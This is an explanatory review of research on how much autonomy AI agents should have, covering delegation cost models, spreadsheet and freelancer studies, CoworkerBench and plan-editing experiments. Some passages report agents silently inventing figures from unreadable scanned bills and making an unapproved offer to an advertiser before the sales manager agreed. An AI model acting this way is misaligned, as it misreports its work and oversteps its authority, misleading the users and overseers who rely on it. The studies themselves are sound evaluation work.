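# When more autonomous AI agents lower task success for ordinary users

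## Agent autonomy and success from the user's side

An AI agent is a software system, built on one or more AI models, that works on a user's task by taking actions such as opening files, running code, searching the web or filling in forms. An agent's autonomy is how much it does before the user must decide, approve or correct something. More autonomy can save the user time, but it can also leave them with a worse result or with mistakes to fix.

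Spreadsheet work, which researchers have also used to compare whole-task handover with help on single steps, illustrates the difference. Suppose an office manager has two thousand customer records to clean before a mailing on Friday. Some customers appear twice, and the dates come in three formats. The manager can clean the sheet by hand. With *step-by-step assistance*, the manager stays in charge of the task and gets AI help with single steps, such as a formula that converts the dates, which the manager pastes in and checks before turning to the duplicates. With *plan approval*, an agent lists its planned steps, and the manager can edit the list before anything happens. If the agent plans to merge all rows that share a postal address, a manager who knows that many customers live in the same household would remove that step. Under *full delegation*, the manager hands over the file with one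 instruction and judges only the file that comes back. By then the agent may have merged those rows, and the manager may not notice that sixty people are missing because the sheet looks tidy.

Products offer these modes in different ways. An *interactive agent* edits files or takes actions while the user watches and steers. An *autonomous agent* receives a task and returns when it has finished. Some papers call these "sync" and "async" agents. Many interactive agents also have an *auto-approve* setting, which lets them act without asking the user to confirm each action.

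### Latitude and capability

Autonomy in this sense is a setting of the product, so a strong agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and even a weak one may run alone on a simple job. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) illustrates this by applying the same model, tools and request to five user roles, ordered from most user control to least. The request is for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help. Then come collaborator, consultant and approver, and finally observer, who can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch. Step-by-step assistance matches the operator's role, and plan approval falls somewhere around collaborator and consultant. The scheme is conceptual and not based on measurements of real users,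 but it shows that the same agent could be built at any of the five levels.

*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a governance framework, gives organisations separate scales for an agent's capability and its autonomy, so that capability informs how much autonomy they allow but does not determine it. Evaluators often blur the two. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, most evaluations of agent autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. A high score on such a benchmark is evidence of what an agent can do alone, but it does not show whether the user gains by leaving it alone.

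A company can change an agent's latitude without changing the model. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced such a change for several subscription plans of its coding agent, citing among other reasons that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably concerned safe, routine commands, as Anthropic notes, but users may also have been approving prompts without reading them. If so, the agent already had more autonomy in practice than its setting suggested.

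### The users and what can change for them

In this section, ordinary users are people who use agents for their own work and did not build them. They include working programmers and the growing number of other people who use programmers' tools. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people. After software, the largest occupational groups were business and finance, arts and media, management, and the sciences. On average, these people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it, so they typically handed over only some of the decisions to the agent.

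Four outcomes can vary for such a user. One is *task success*, which means that the result meets the user's own requirements and doesn't just pass an automatic test. This is hard to observe from outside. Anthropic had a model read each transcript and counted a "verified success" only where there was also hard evidence, such as passing tests or explicit confirmation from the user. Sessions by apparent novices met that standard 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users with intermediate or greater expertise in the task. A model inferred both expertise and outcome from the same transcript, so part of the gap could come from the measurement. Anthropic also acknowledges that it cannot see what happened to the work afterwards. Still, success seems to depend on the user as well as the model.

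*Total user time* is all the time a person spends on a task, whether instructing the agent, waiting idle for it, or checking and repairing its work. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which estimates the economic value of AI output per unit of energy, counts an expert's time with AI this way, including setup, prompting, monitoring, waiting for output, review and correction.

Users can work faster but understand the result less. In *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025), 20 students worked with both a coding assistant and a more autonomous coding agent. The agent helped them finish more tasks correctly, but 55% said they understood the assistant's output better.

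The last is *calibrated trust*, which means trusting the agent when it is right and distrusting it when it is wrong. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which 50 professional analysts worked with an agent that favoured a randomly assigned option. The analysts chose that option 86% of the time. This suggests that a person can keep the formal power to decide and still adopt the agent's choice. It does not show that the analysts were making mistakes, because such decisions often have more than one reasonable answer.

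### Counting the minutes

Suppose the spreadsheet takes *T* minutes by hand. Full delegation costs *s* minutes to write the instruction and *v* minutes to check what comes back. With probability *p* the result is good and the user is done; otherwise repair takes *r* minutes. The expected cost is

*s* + *v* + (1 − *p*)*r*

For an invented example, let *T* = 60, *s* = 5, *v* = 10 and *r* = 75, all in minutes. Repair takes longer than the original job because the manager has to work out what the agent did to the file and undo it before starting again. At *p* = 0.6, delegation takes 5 + 10 + 0.4 × 75 = 45 minutes on average, which is less than the 60 minutes the job takes without the agent. At *p* = 0.3, it takes 67.5 minutes on average, so the manager would be better off not using the agent.

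Step-by-step work on the same sheet might take 5 minutes of asking and 30 minutes of doing, with a 10% chance of a 30-minute repair, or 38 minutes on average. The repair is shorter because the manager has seen every step and knows where to look.

| Chance that the agent's result is good | Full delegation | Step-by-step assistance | By hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 67.5 min | 38 min | 60 min |
| 0.6 | 45 min | 38 min | 60 min |
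| 0.9 | 22.5 min | 38 min | 60 min |

Delegation becomes faster than working by hand at *p* = 0.4, but faster than step-by-step assistance only at about 0.69. Between those values, users who compare delegation with working by hand see a real time saving, even though step-by-step assistance would be faster still. With a perfect agent, delegation can take as little as 15 minutes, while step-by-step assistance still takes 35 minutes of asking and doing unless the AI shortens the steps themselves. The same calculation applies to plan approval: a user recovers the five minutes spent reading a plan if doing so raises *p* by about seven percentage points or makes repairs sufficiently shorter.

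Researchers at OpenAI made a similar calculation in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). They collected office tasks from 44 occupations and had experts compare AI output with a professional's work. A task took a professional 404 minutes on average, and reviewing an AI deliverable took 109 minutes. Based on completion time alone, GPT-5 appeared 90 times faster than the professionals. When the researchers added the time to review the output, and to redo the whole task whenever the output failed to beat the professional's, the speedup fell to 1.12 times. For the older GPT-4o, the speedup fell from 327 times to 0.87, which is slower than working unaided.

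These are estimates, since nobody carried out the workflow, and the redo rule is harsh because many of the losing outputs were usable, just not as good. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, recalculates the GPT-5 figure without assuming how much work a repair takes and gets a range of 1.12 to 3.56 times. On the other hand, the tasks came with full written instructions, so the calculation has no equivalent of *s*.

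The models are also old. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published in September 2026, reports that the new model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and took roughly 40 minutes a task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took roughly 75 minutes. Scores on that test don't carry over to GDPval, but reliability and running time have both clearly improved. However, as Lijo points out, even an instant, flawless model could make the GDPval workflow at most about 3.7 times faster if a person still spends 109 minutes reviewing each output.

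### Errors, waiting and learning

The formula holds only if ten minutes of checking finds every error, and often it won't. Lijo imagines two analysts who receive the same AI draft of a brief that takes ninety minutes to write by hand. One checks it against the sources, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in thirty-four minutes. The other likes the draft, accepts it unchecked and finishes in six. The second analyst looks far more productive if only time is measured, but that brief still contains two wrong figures that someone will have to deal with later.

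Lijo draws on an earlier experiment in which consultants worked on a task chosen to lie outside what GPT-4 did well. Without AI, they were right 84.5% of the time and took 37.7 minutes. With GPT-4 and some instruction in prompting, they were right 60% of the time and took 26.2 minutes. GPT-4 saved 11.5 minutes per task but led to 24.5 more wrong answers per hundred, so it saved time overall only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to correct. In most consulting work, correcting one seems to take much longer than that.

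Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, build imperfect checking into a formal model. If a worker succeeds with probability *p*<sub>w</sub> and the AI with probability *p*<sub>a</sub>, and checking catches a share φ of the AI's errors, which the worker then redoes by hand, the chance of success under delegation is

*p*<sub>a</sub> + (1 − *p*<sub>a</sub>) φ *p*<sub>w</sub>

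In Huang and colleagues' illustration, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%, so delegating without checking lowers task success by ten percentage points. Catching half the AI's errors raises success to about 78%, and the worker breaks even by catching about 38% of them. Huang and colleagues also prove that a tiny difference in checking skill can change the worker's best choice from manual work to delegation, or from checked to unchecked delegation. This happens even with perfectly rational workers, and what is best for the worker's own effort may be worse for the employer. The theorem does not establish how often real workers are near such a threshold, which would have to be measured.

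The formula also leaves out waiting time, which doesn't matter if the user has other work to do or other agents to run, but matters a great deal if not. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, participants who solved the task spent 12.5 minutes of their own effort with the agent and 25.1 with the assistant. Adding the agent's running time brought its total to 27.9 minutes. The agent therefore halved the time if the person did something else while it ran, and slightly lengthened it if they only waited. One participant wrote of "just kind of sitting there". In the spreadsheet example, forty idle minutes would raise the best case from 22.5 minutes to 62.5. Running several agents in parallel removes the idle time, but the user still has to check and repair each one's work.

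Over many tasks, a user may get better at instructing an agent and spotting its usual mistakes, but may also lose the practice needed to check its work. Wu, Ziems and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Does AI Augment Work?* that the tasks easiest to delegate, which are frequent, well defined and easy to verify, are the ones through which junior workers learn to judge results. This worry is plausible, but it comes from a workshop's discussions, and confirming it would take years of observation. For the shorter term, they suggest delegating more where a person can inspect the output, undo errors and tolerate the consequences of a serious one.

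### Three comparisons

Much of the disagreement about autonomy comes from studies that compare different things.

Some studies compare working with AI to working without it. These include the consultants' experiment and a trial by the evaluation organisation METR, in which early-2025 tools slowed experienced programmers by 19%. Such results are relevant to whether people should use the tools at all, but they cannot show whether the same people would have done better with a more or less autonomous agent.

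Other studies compare one tool with another. Chen and colleagues compared GitHub Copilot, with a choice of several models, to OpenHands running on Claude Sonnet 3.7. OpenHands had more autonomy, but it also had a different interface and could search the web and run code by itself. In addition, all the participants already used Copilot, and none had used a coding agent. Any of these factors could cause a difference in results.

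To isolate autonomy, a researcher has to keep the model and the tasks the same and vary only how much the agent does before the user steps in. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, came close to this by simulating an agent with fixed speed and accuracy. Their 48 participants supervised it on shopping, image-editing and cooking-game tasks, sometimes checking only at the end and sometimes at intermediate points too. The intermediate checks cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.54%. They cut the time by about 29% when the agent's error came early, but added 4.5% when it came late, because the user had stopped to approve steps that were fine. However, the experimenters had planted an error in six of every seven trials, which favours checking. A more reliable agent would leave fewer errors for the intermediate checks to catch.

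Some company figures resemble this design but lack random assignment. Anthropic reports that among its business customers, people who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). The product is the same and the setting differs, but people with plenty of routine work or good automatic tests may have been the ones who switched auto mode on. That would be a *selection effect*, a distortion that arises because the people or tasks being compared were not chosen at random, and it could produce this gap even if auto mode had no effect on anyone's output.

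## Handing over a whole office task or single steps

*Do It For Me vs. Do It With Me* (Khurana, Su and colleagues, 2025) compared whole-task automation with step-by-step help in Google Sheets and Figma, a program for designing web pages and apps. The same 20 people used two assistants built for the study, both of which worked in both programs. AutoCopilot tried to carry out the whole task from a typed request. GuidedCopilot explained the task step by step and offered to do the simple steps itself. People got much further with GuidedCopilot. This is weaker evidence against full delegation than it appears, because the assistants differed in several ways besides autonomy and AutoCopilot performed poorly.

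### Two assistants for the same tasks

In one Sheets task, participants had to colour every quantity above 40 in an inventory and then bring in the matching product names from a second sheet. With AutoCopilot, they typed what they wanted, and GPT-4 identified the intention and extracted details such as the column and the threshold. AutoCopilot then searched a set of basic scripts that the researchers had written for the study's tasks, picked one, filled in the details and ran it. If it found no suitable script, it showed an error message. If it matched the details wrongly, it ran the script anyway and could colour the entire sheet, so users discovered the mistake only after the sheet had changed.

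GuidedCopilot, which ran on GPT-4o, answered requests with written steps alongside pictures of the relevant menus and buttons. The researchers had also scripted 25 routine operations for each program, such as sorting data or creating a chart, and GuidedCopilot offered these at matching steps. The user decided whether to run them and could first correct details that the model had extracted from the request, such as a wrong column.

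Most participants came through a university's mailing lists. Eleven of the 20 had no background in computer science, nine used spreadsheets often, and none had ever used Figma. Each person attempted two tasks with each assistant, in random order, in a session of about an hour.

The researchers scored the work against a reference solution, which listed the steps and software features each task required. Completion is the share of those steps that a participant completed, and accuracy is how correctly they did the steps they completed.

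| | AutoCopilot | GuidedCopilot |
|---|---|---|
| Completion, Sheets | 35.0% | 88.5% |
| Completion, Figma | 20.0% | 55.0% |
| Accuracy on the completed part, Sheets | 12% | 82% |
| Accuracy on the completed part, Figma | 5% | 40% |
| People who finished the task, Sheets | 0 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| People who finished the task, Figma | 0 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Trial-and-error attempts, both programs | 192 | 89 |

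Multiplying the averages gives a rough idea of how much of a Sheets task ended up right: about 4% with AutoCopilot and 73% with GuidedCopilot. For Figma, the figures are 1% and 22%. (The six people who finished in Figma are a puzzle, because the same results give 75% as the highest completion anyone reached there with GuidedCopilot. The gaps are too wide for this to matter much.)

Participants made more trial-and-error attempts with AutoCopilot than with GuidedCopilot, and mostly for different reasons. About 75% of the attempts with AutoCopilot, or roughly 144, were to undo something it had done wrong. With GuidedCopilot, only 15%, or about 13, were to correct the automation, and more than half were to adjust a size or a colour to the participant's liking. One computer science professional wanted a simple page with a username and a password, but gave up on AutoCopilot because it kept putting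 back things they had removed. They later finished a task with GuidedCopilot. Six people abandoned AutoCopilot altogether.

Six of the 20 participants nevertheless preferred AutoCopilot. Most of them were men who worked in computer science. They liked that it attempted the complete task and felt it saved them time. They were also comfortable repairing what it produced, at least in Figma, where a wrong template was easier to fix than tangled formulas and data in Sheets. One said, "I just want to get the work done", and was happy to have a template to improve. A participant over 55 preferred it because they lacked the patience to experiment by hand.

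Nobody finished a task with AutoCopilot, so these preferences aren't evidence that it gave anyone a better result during the session. But they make sense once you count the time it takes to fix a draft. A bad draft may be worth having if you can fix it in five minutes, but it may be worse than a blank page if you have never opened Figma.

Sixteen of the 20 people also said GuidedCopilot helped them learn the steps, and about half applied what they had learned in Figma to a later task. With AutoCopilot, 11 felt dependent on the assistant and doubted they could do a similar task alone. All of this happened within the same hour, so it is not evidence of lasting skill.

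### How much of the gap comes from autonomy

AutoCopilot had little chance of finishing these tasks. Khurana and colleagues chose tasks that would take several rounds of help, but AutoCopilot looked for a single script to match each request. If a request asked for several things, it could fail to find a script that covered them all. The researchers left such failures in to mirror the commercial assistants of the time. They also instructed the model always to attempt full automation, so it could not automate part of a task and explain the rest.

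This means a success probability of zero in the earlier cost formula, and full delegation is rarely worthwhile at that probability. A tool with the same autonomy and better scripts would have scored higher, but we can't estimate how much higher from this experiment.

The tutorial's pictures also make the comparison harder to interpret. When AutoCopilot failed, its users had a short text answer, while GuidedCopilot's users had an illustrated tutorial. In Figma, which was new to everyone, the tutorial alone might account for much of the 35-point difference in completion. Testing this would have required a group with the tutorial but no automation, or a group with both AutoCopilot and the tutorial. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test the features separately and say that doing so would have made the study less realistic.

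The scoring may also have favoured GuidedCopilot. For the product names, the reference solution called for VLOOKUP, a formula that finds a value in another table. GuidedCopilot's instructions came from the software's own documentation, where such features are the standard method. It is unclear how many points a user would have earned if a script had filled in the right names, although an office manager would only care whether the names were right. The two assistants also used different models and search methods, but this probably mattered less.

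So the experiment cannot measure how large the effect of autonomy is, but it does show how autonomy can hurt. Both assistants could misread a request. In GuidedCopilot, the misreading appeared in a field that the user could edit before acting on it, whereas in AutoCopilot, the user discovered it only after it had damaged the sheet. This difference in autonomy probably explains much of the undoing, but not all of it, because AutoCopilot also made more mistakes. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) studies a spreadsheet agent that gives users a similar chance to step in by letting them inspect and steer its steps.

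### What spreadsheet agents can now do alone

AutoCopilot is also a poor guide to current automation. *Mind the Gap* (2026), from Microsoft Research, tested models on 200 practical Word, Excel and PowerPoint tasks from China's national computer exam. When a model had to write its code in one go, without running it or seeing the result, the best score was 36.6% of the available points. This setup is similar to AutoCopilot's. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which could run its code, check the result and try again, scored 68.8%. Its underlying model, GPT-5.5, scored 36.2% in a single attempt.

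Part of that improvement came from better access to Office's own automation tools, not from the repeated attempts. Still, it suggests that letting an agent work longer before it returns to the user can improve the result, provided the agent uses the time to find its own mistakes. The agents still scored below exam candidates, whose solutions averaged 95.5%. Nearly all of the agents' code ran without errors, but it often performed the wrong operation. A user who only checks whether the agent finished would miss such mistakes.

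Newer agents do better still on some whole workbooks. *MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on building financial spreadsheets from scratch. The best agent scored 92.4 out of 100 on the easy tasks, which need no deep financial knowledge. The best score was 72.6 on medium-hard tasks, which recent graduates could not complete without an experienced colleague's help. Even the easy tasks require more than sorting a list and drawing a chart, so a current agent would very likely finish the Sheets tasks that AutoCopilot failed.

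Yen and colleagues also found that the same models did substantially better in the laboratories' own agent products than in a framework the researchers had built themselves. This is another reason for caution about AutoCopilot, which was a research prototype. The result of comparing two home-made assistants may depend more on how well each was built than on how much each left to the user.

Some of the remaining faults would trouble a user only later. Several agents pasted in numbers instead of formulas. The numbers were usually correct, so the spreadsheet would pass a quick check, but if a manager then changed the assumed growth rate, the other figures would not update.

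Some users find the software itself hard to use. *From Struggle to Success* (2026) studied step-by-step guidance for people who use screen readers, which turn what is on a screen into speech or braille. One participant ignored the guidance and used a coding agent to complete an Excel task without ever opening Excel. Along the way, the agent accidentally emptied the file. Full delegation let this person skip an interface that is slow to navigate by ear, but it risked errors that they may find hard to spot.

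### Forty-eight freelancers and three workflows

In their experiment, Khurana and colleagues decided who used which assistant, whereas Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, let workers use any tools they liked, including AI. They hired 48 freelancers, three for each of 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design, and recorded their screens, mouse movements and keystrokes. The tasks included matching invoices, checking attendance records and designing a company's landing page.

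An average recording contained 981 actions, even after the researchers had merged repeated keystrokes and scrolls. They wrote a program that split each recording into steps wherever the screen changed a lot, such as at a switch from a browser to a spreadsheet. A language model then merged steps that belonged together and described the goal of each. The result is a *workflow*, a list of steps that can be compared with another person's list or an agent's.

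Freelancers used AI in 24.5% of the human workflows. In three-quarters of those, they used it for single steps, such as asking ChatGPT for design ideas before continuing by hand. In the other quarter, they used it for the whole task. Compared with freelancers who used no AI, those who used it for single steps worked 24.3% faster, and those who used it for whole tasks worked 17.7% slower.

The 17.7% slowdown is based on only about three freelancers. About 12 of the 48 workflows (24.5%) involved AI, and the slowdown comes from a quarter of those. If two of the three freelancers had taken as long as their unaided colleagues and the third had taken 53% longer, the average slowdown would be 17.7%, so one unusually slow session could account for the whole figure. Each task had only three workers, so each of these freelancers could be compared with at most two others on the same task. The 24.3%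 speedup is based on about nine workflows, which is more but still not many.

Wang and colleagues offer two explanations for the slowdown. One is that people spent time checking, debugging and correcting the AI's work, which can take longer than doing the task by hand. The other is a selection effect: freelancers with less expertise in a task were more likely to hand over all of it. Even without AI, they would probably have been slower than their colleagues, and they may also need longer to find an AI's mistakes. If so, the 17.7% slowdown could appear even if delegation had saved each of them time.

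The recordings cannot separate the two explanations. The researchers did not measure expertise in advance and mainly inferred it from how quickly and how well people worked, so they cannot compare a slow delegator with an equally inexpert person who did the task by hand. The speedup may also reflect expertise, because people who know a task well also know which step is worth giving to ChatGPT. To settle the question, researchers would have to randomly assign people either to hand over the task or to ask for help with steps.

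The recordings show more clearly how the work itself changed. Freelancers who used no AI shared 84.0% of their steps with one another. Those who used AI for single steps shared 76.8% of their steps with this unaided group, so they were still doing roughly the same job with one new tool. For those who handed over the whole task, the overlap was only 40.3%. They spent their time moving files around, writing to the AI, and reviewing and debugging its programs. The samples are small here too, but the gap is much larger, as one would expect from full delegation. It also fits *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026), in which 73 experienced agent users considered the most severe failures the hardest to notice.

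Handing over a whole task was still the less common choice a year later, at least in chatbots. In *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), an analysis of about 250,000 conversations, the person led and the AI assisted in 72% of them, while the AI worked largely alone in 18.2%. This split also varied a good deal between conversations about the same kind of task. So people who delegate differ from people who don't in ways that the kind of task doesn't explain, and any comparison that lets users choose whether to delegate will have the problem that Wang and colleagues describe.

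### The agents on the same 16 tasks

Wang and colleagues also gave every task to four agents to do alone: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and two versions of the open-source OpenHands, one running on GPT-4o and the other on Claude Sonnet 4. Automatic tests awarded credit at several checkpoints in each task. The people averaged 84.6% and the agents 47.3%. Among the agents, Manus scored highest at 53.0% and OpenHands with GPT-4o scored lowest at 34.5%.

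| Skill | People | Average agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 82.3% | 52.1% | 71.9% |
| Engineering | 91.7% | 25.0% | 41.7% |
| Computation | 71.5% | 49.3% | 67.4% |
| Writing | 94.4% | 64.6% | 91.7% |
| Design | 91.7% | 60.6% | 65.0% |

The best agent came close to people in writing and computation, though no single agent was best at everything. Engineering scores were low partly because agents often had trouble setting up software or reaching the internal websites in the test environment. But the automatic tests missed things a client would notice. Two of the three freelancers who designed a landing page made it work on several kinds of device, while every agent produced a page for laptops only.

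On the tasks that both a person and an agent completed successfully, the agents took 88.3% less time, so work that took a person an hour would take an agent about seven minutes. A freelancer charged $24.79 per task on average, while OpenHands cost $0.94 with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4.

Agents can be this fast while people who hand over whole tasks get slower, mainly because the seven minutes, like the GDPval speedups, don't include the user's own time. The agents' results are so unreliable that checking and repairing them can easily take up the 53 minutes saved. The freelancers also may not have been using these agents.

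Some of the mistakes were also slow to catch. One agent, asked to copy figures from scanned bills into a spreadsheet, could not read the images, so it made up plausible numbers and put them into a tidy Excel file without saying so. Another could not extract the figures from company reports the user had supplied, so it looked for other copies online. In data analysis, 37.5% of the agents' attempts contained calculation errors, often because the agent had misunderstood the instructions. To catch an invented number, the user has to go back to the original bill, and checking every bill repeats much of the work.

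Wang and colleagues then tried dividing a task between a person and an agent. Manus had failed a data-analysis task because it could not navigate the folders to the files it needed. In a second run, a person went through the folders and collected the files, and Manus did the rest. It produced a correct spreadsheet and completed the analysis 68.7% faster than a person working alone.

This is a single case, and the researchers chose the human step after seeing where the agent got stuck. A user delegating a task for the first time wouldn't know this. The person did one small thing at the start, and the agent then carried out the whole analysis alone. Most of the gain came from leaving the agent this long stretch of work, which it could do well, so the example only partly favours step-by-step assistance.

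The kind of help an agent received also mattered. For the scanned bills, the researchers gave an agent a description of how a person had done the task, and it then went through the bills one by one and copied the figures correctly. The same kind of description didn't help Manus with its folders, probably because Manus could already work out the steps but couldn't operate the file system. To choose the right help, a user has to know why the agent is failing.

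### People and agents in the same seat in 2026

The gap in success between people and agents has since reversed in at least one test of office work. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) placed agents in a simulated company for a working day, where colleagues played by a language model sent them requests by email, chat and calendar. The tasks were technically easy, such as updating a schedule and telling the right people about it. A checklist specified what the agent had to do and what it had to leave alone.

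Professionals who did the tasks in place of the agent met 39.6% of the checks when working alone, and an AI assistant raised this by 20.2 percentage points. On tasks where people and agents were graded on the same checks, the average agent scored 26 points higher than the people on technical checks, even though the people had an AI assistant on about two-thirds of their workdays. In Wang and colleagues' study a year earlier, people had led by 37 points.

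However, the comparison favours the agents. The simulated clock ran eight times faster than real time for the people, so someone who spent one minute reading a contract used up eight minutes of the simulated day. Each of an agent's turns took 30 simulated seconds no matter how much it read. The professionals were also new to the company, and an employee who knew the colleagues and the rules would presumably have done better. Barres and colleagues treat the human scores as a lower bound.

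Agents scored one point higher than people on checks of discretion and fairness, such as keeping a confidence, but that difference is too small to distinguish from zero. Reliability was also a problem. The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort, solved 84.0% of the tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 50.0% in all three.

In one task, a television station had to move a show, which displaced an advertiser. The agent rebuilt the schedule and told everyone who needed to know. In two of three attempts, it also offered the advertiser a new slot before the sales manager had agreed. In one of those attempts, it tried to withdraw the offer, but the advertiser had already read it. A person who saw the draft first could easily have stopped the offer if they knew that the decision was the sales manager's.

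A second model could not reliably do that checking either. Barres and colleagues asked five models to read finished workdays and judge whether the agent had handled them well, without showing them the list of checks. Four of the five objected to fewer than half of the failed runs. None of them objected to the unapproved offer, and one said the slot was the agent's to schedule.

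## Letting users correct the agent's plan and actions

A person can stop an agent's mistake only if they see it in time and recognise it as a mistake. Users of the guided assistant in the Sheets and Figma experiment had that chance and got much further than users of the automatic one, but the two assistants differed in too many other ways to show how much being able to correct mistakes helped. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) came closer to isolating this effect. Its 248 participants used the same agent for the same six errands, and differed only in which parts of the work they could correct. On average, this control made almost no difference to success, because users fixed some of the agent's mistakes but added some of their own.

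### Six errands under four conditions

The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which was already an old model when the study appeared. Its tasks were to exchange currency, pay off a credit card, book a television repair, set alarms, book flights and plan a trip to Japan. All the tasks were simulated, so no real money moved. The agent first wrote a plan in numbered steps, then turned each step into a single action, such as a call to a booking service with the date and city filled in.

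Planning and execution could each be automatic or open to the user, which gave four conditions. When planning was open, the user could add, delete, reword or split steps before the agent started. When execution was open, the user saw each action before the agent took it and could approve it, comment on it or replace it. When a stage was automatic, the user accepted whatever the agent produced.

The table shows execution accuracy, the share of errands that ended with the correct result. Harmless extra steps, such as an unnecessary flight search, did not count as errors.

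| Errand | Both automatic | User corrects actions | User edits plan | User does both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Credit card payment | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Television repair | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| Alarms | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Flights | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Trip to Japan | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| **Average** | **0.54** | **0.53** | **0.47** | **0.56** |

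People who edited the plan and checked every action got the right result about as often as people who did neither. The differences between the averages are small enough to be due to chance.

The first three errands came with flawed plans and the last three with sound ones. When users could correct both the plan and the actions, average success rose from 41% to 47% on the errands with flawed plans and fell from 66% to 65% on those with sound ones. Users who could edit the plan but not the actions did worse on both groups of errands, because they could damage a plan but had no way to repair the consequences.

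### Rescued plans and spoiled plans

In the currency errand, the user wanted two transactions, but the agent's plan put both into one step. The agent turned each step into one action, so it carried out only one transaction. Nobody succeeded without editing the plan. Even users who checked every action failed, because by then they could no longer add a step. Users who could edit the plan only had to split the step in two, but just 10–13% got the right result. That is a low rate, though the flaw was unusual. The plan mentioned both transactions, so it looked complete, and users had to remember from the tutorial that each step could produce only one action.

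In the alarm task, by contrast, the original plan was perfect, and letting users edit it lowered the agent's success rate from 95% to 75%. When He et al. excluded the plans that editing had made worse, the rate returned to 94%, so the edits probably caused the drop.

For the trip to Japan, the plan was sound, but the agent had to choose between several itineraries and usually picked one that didn't match the request. Letting users correct its actions raised success from 6% to 23%, but more than three-quarters of them still ended up with the wrong trip.

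The currency and alarm errands give a rough idea of when plan editing pays. Suppose that a share *q* of plans is flawed, that users rescue a flawed plan with probability *f*, and that they spoil a sound one with probability *b*. Editing raises success if

*qf* > (1 − *q*)*b*

With automatic execution, the estimates are *f* = 0.10 from the currency errand and *b* = 0.20 from the alarm errand, so editing would help only if more than two-thirds of plans were flawed. If users can also correct the actions, *f* is 0.13 and *b* is 0.07, and the threshold drops to about one-third. Two errands are far too few to estimate these probabilities reliably. But the inequality shows how the same editing buttons could help with a weak agent and do harm with a good one, because more of the good agent's plans are sound to begin with, and editing a sound plan can break it.

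GPT-3.5-turbo also made many mistakes after the planning stage that needed correcting. Even with a perfect plan, about a third of the runs failed, nearly always because the agent filled in a wrong detail or could not produce a valid action. A current model would very likely make far fewer of these mistakes.

However, the experiment may understate the value of user control, because the errands weren't the participants' own. Each participant worked from a written request that the agent had also received, so they knew nothing about the task that the agent didn't. They could check the agent's work, for a bonus of five pence per correct result, but they had no preferences of their own to add. An office manager who knows that many customers share a household can add information that is in neither the spreadsheet nor the instruction.

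### Trust and mental effort

He and colleagues expected that people who worked on a plan would also get better at judging it. They asked each user whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. Trust counted as calibrated if the user trusted a perfect plan or distrusted an imperfect one. The average was 0.50 or 0.51 in all four conditions, so editing the plan did not improve calibration. Since three of the six original plans were perfect, a user who trusted all six without reading them would also score 0.50.

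Among users who had to accept the agent's plan, between 79% and 97% trusted it on each of the three errands where it was flawed. The measure is a little strict, because an imperfect plan could still work. The credit card plan led to the right result in 78% of the automatic runs, so trusting it was quite reasonable. The currency plan never worked without an edit, yet at least 80% of these users trusted it. Trust in the execution was somewhat better calibrated, at 0.64 to 0.66, but user control again had no measurable effect.

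People who edited plans reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and less confidence. The load was heaviest for those involved at both stages. Users who left both stages to the agent were the most confident, although their results were no better than those of users involved at both. Because the agent failed about half the time, lower confidence was arguably more accurate, but the less confident users were no better at judging individual plans. One participant who found the planning hard wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

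### A simulated user with the solution in hand

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, got a much larger gain from a user who did know more than the agent. Magentic-UI is an open-source research prototype from Microsoft that browses the web, runs code and works with files. Users can edit its plan, take over the browser and answer its questions, and it asks for approval before actions that are hard to reverse. The researchers tested it on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark with short, checkable answers that may take several searches or a calculation to find. Magentic-UI completed 30.3% of the questions when running alone on GPT-4o and 51.9% with a simulated user.

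The simulated user was also GPT-4o, but it had no tools. Unlike the agent, it could read the human-written solution plan that the benchmark supplies as background material for each question. It commented on the agent's plan and helped when the agent was stuck. If the agent finished without an answer, the simulated user gave one instead.

These solution plans often contained the answer. Mozannar and colleagues tuned the simulated user's instructions so that it would give hints without revealing the answer, but report that it still leaked the answer in 6% of tasks. That figure covers only tasks in which Magentic-UI gave the final answer. In 18% of tasks, the simulated user, which had the solution plan, gave the final answer. If most of those answers were right, they could account for much of the 21.6 percentage point gain. A user supplying an answer they already have is not what people usually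 mean by human oversight.

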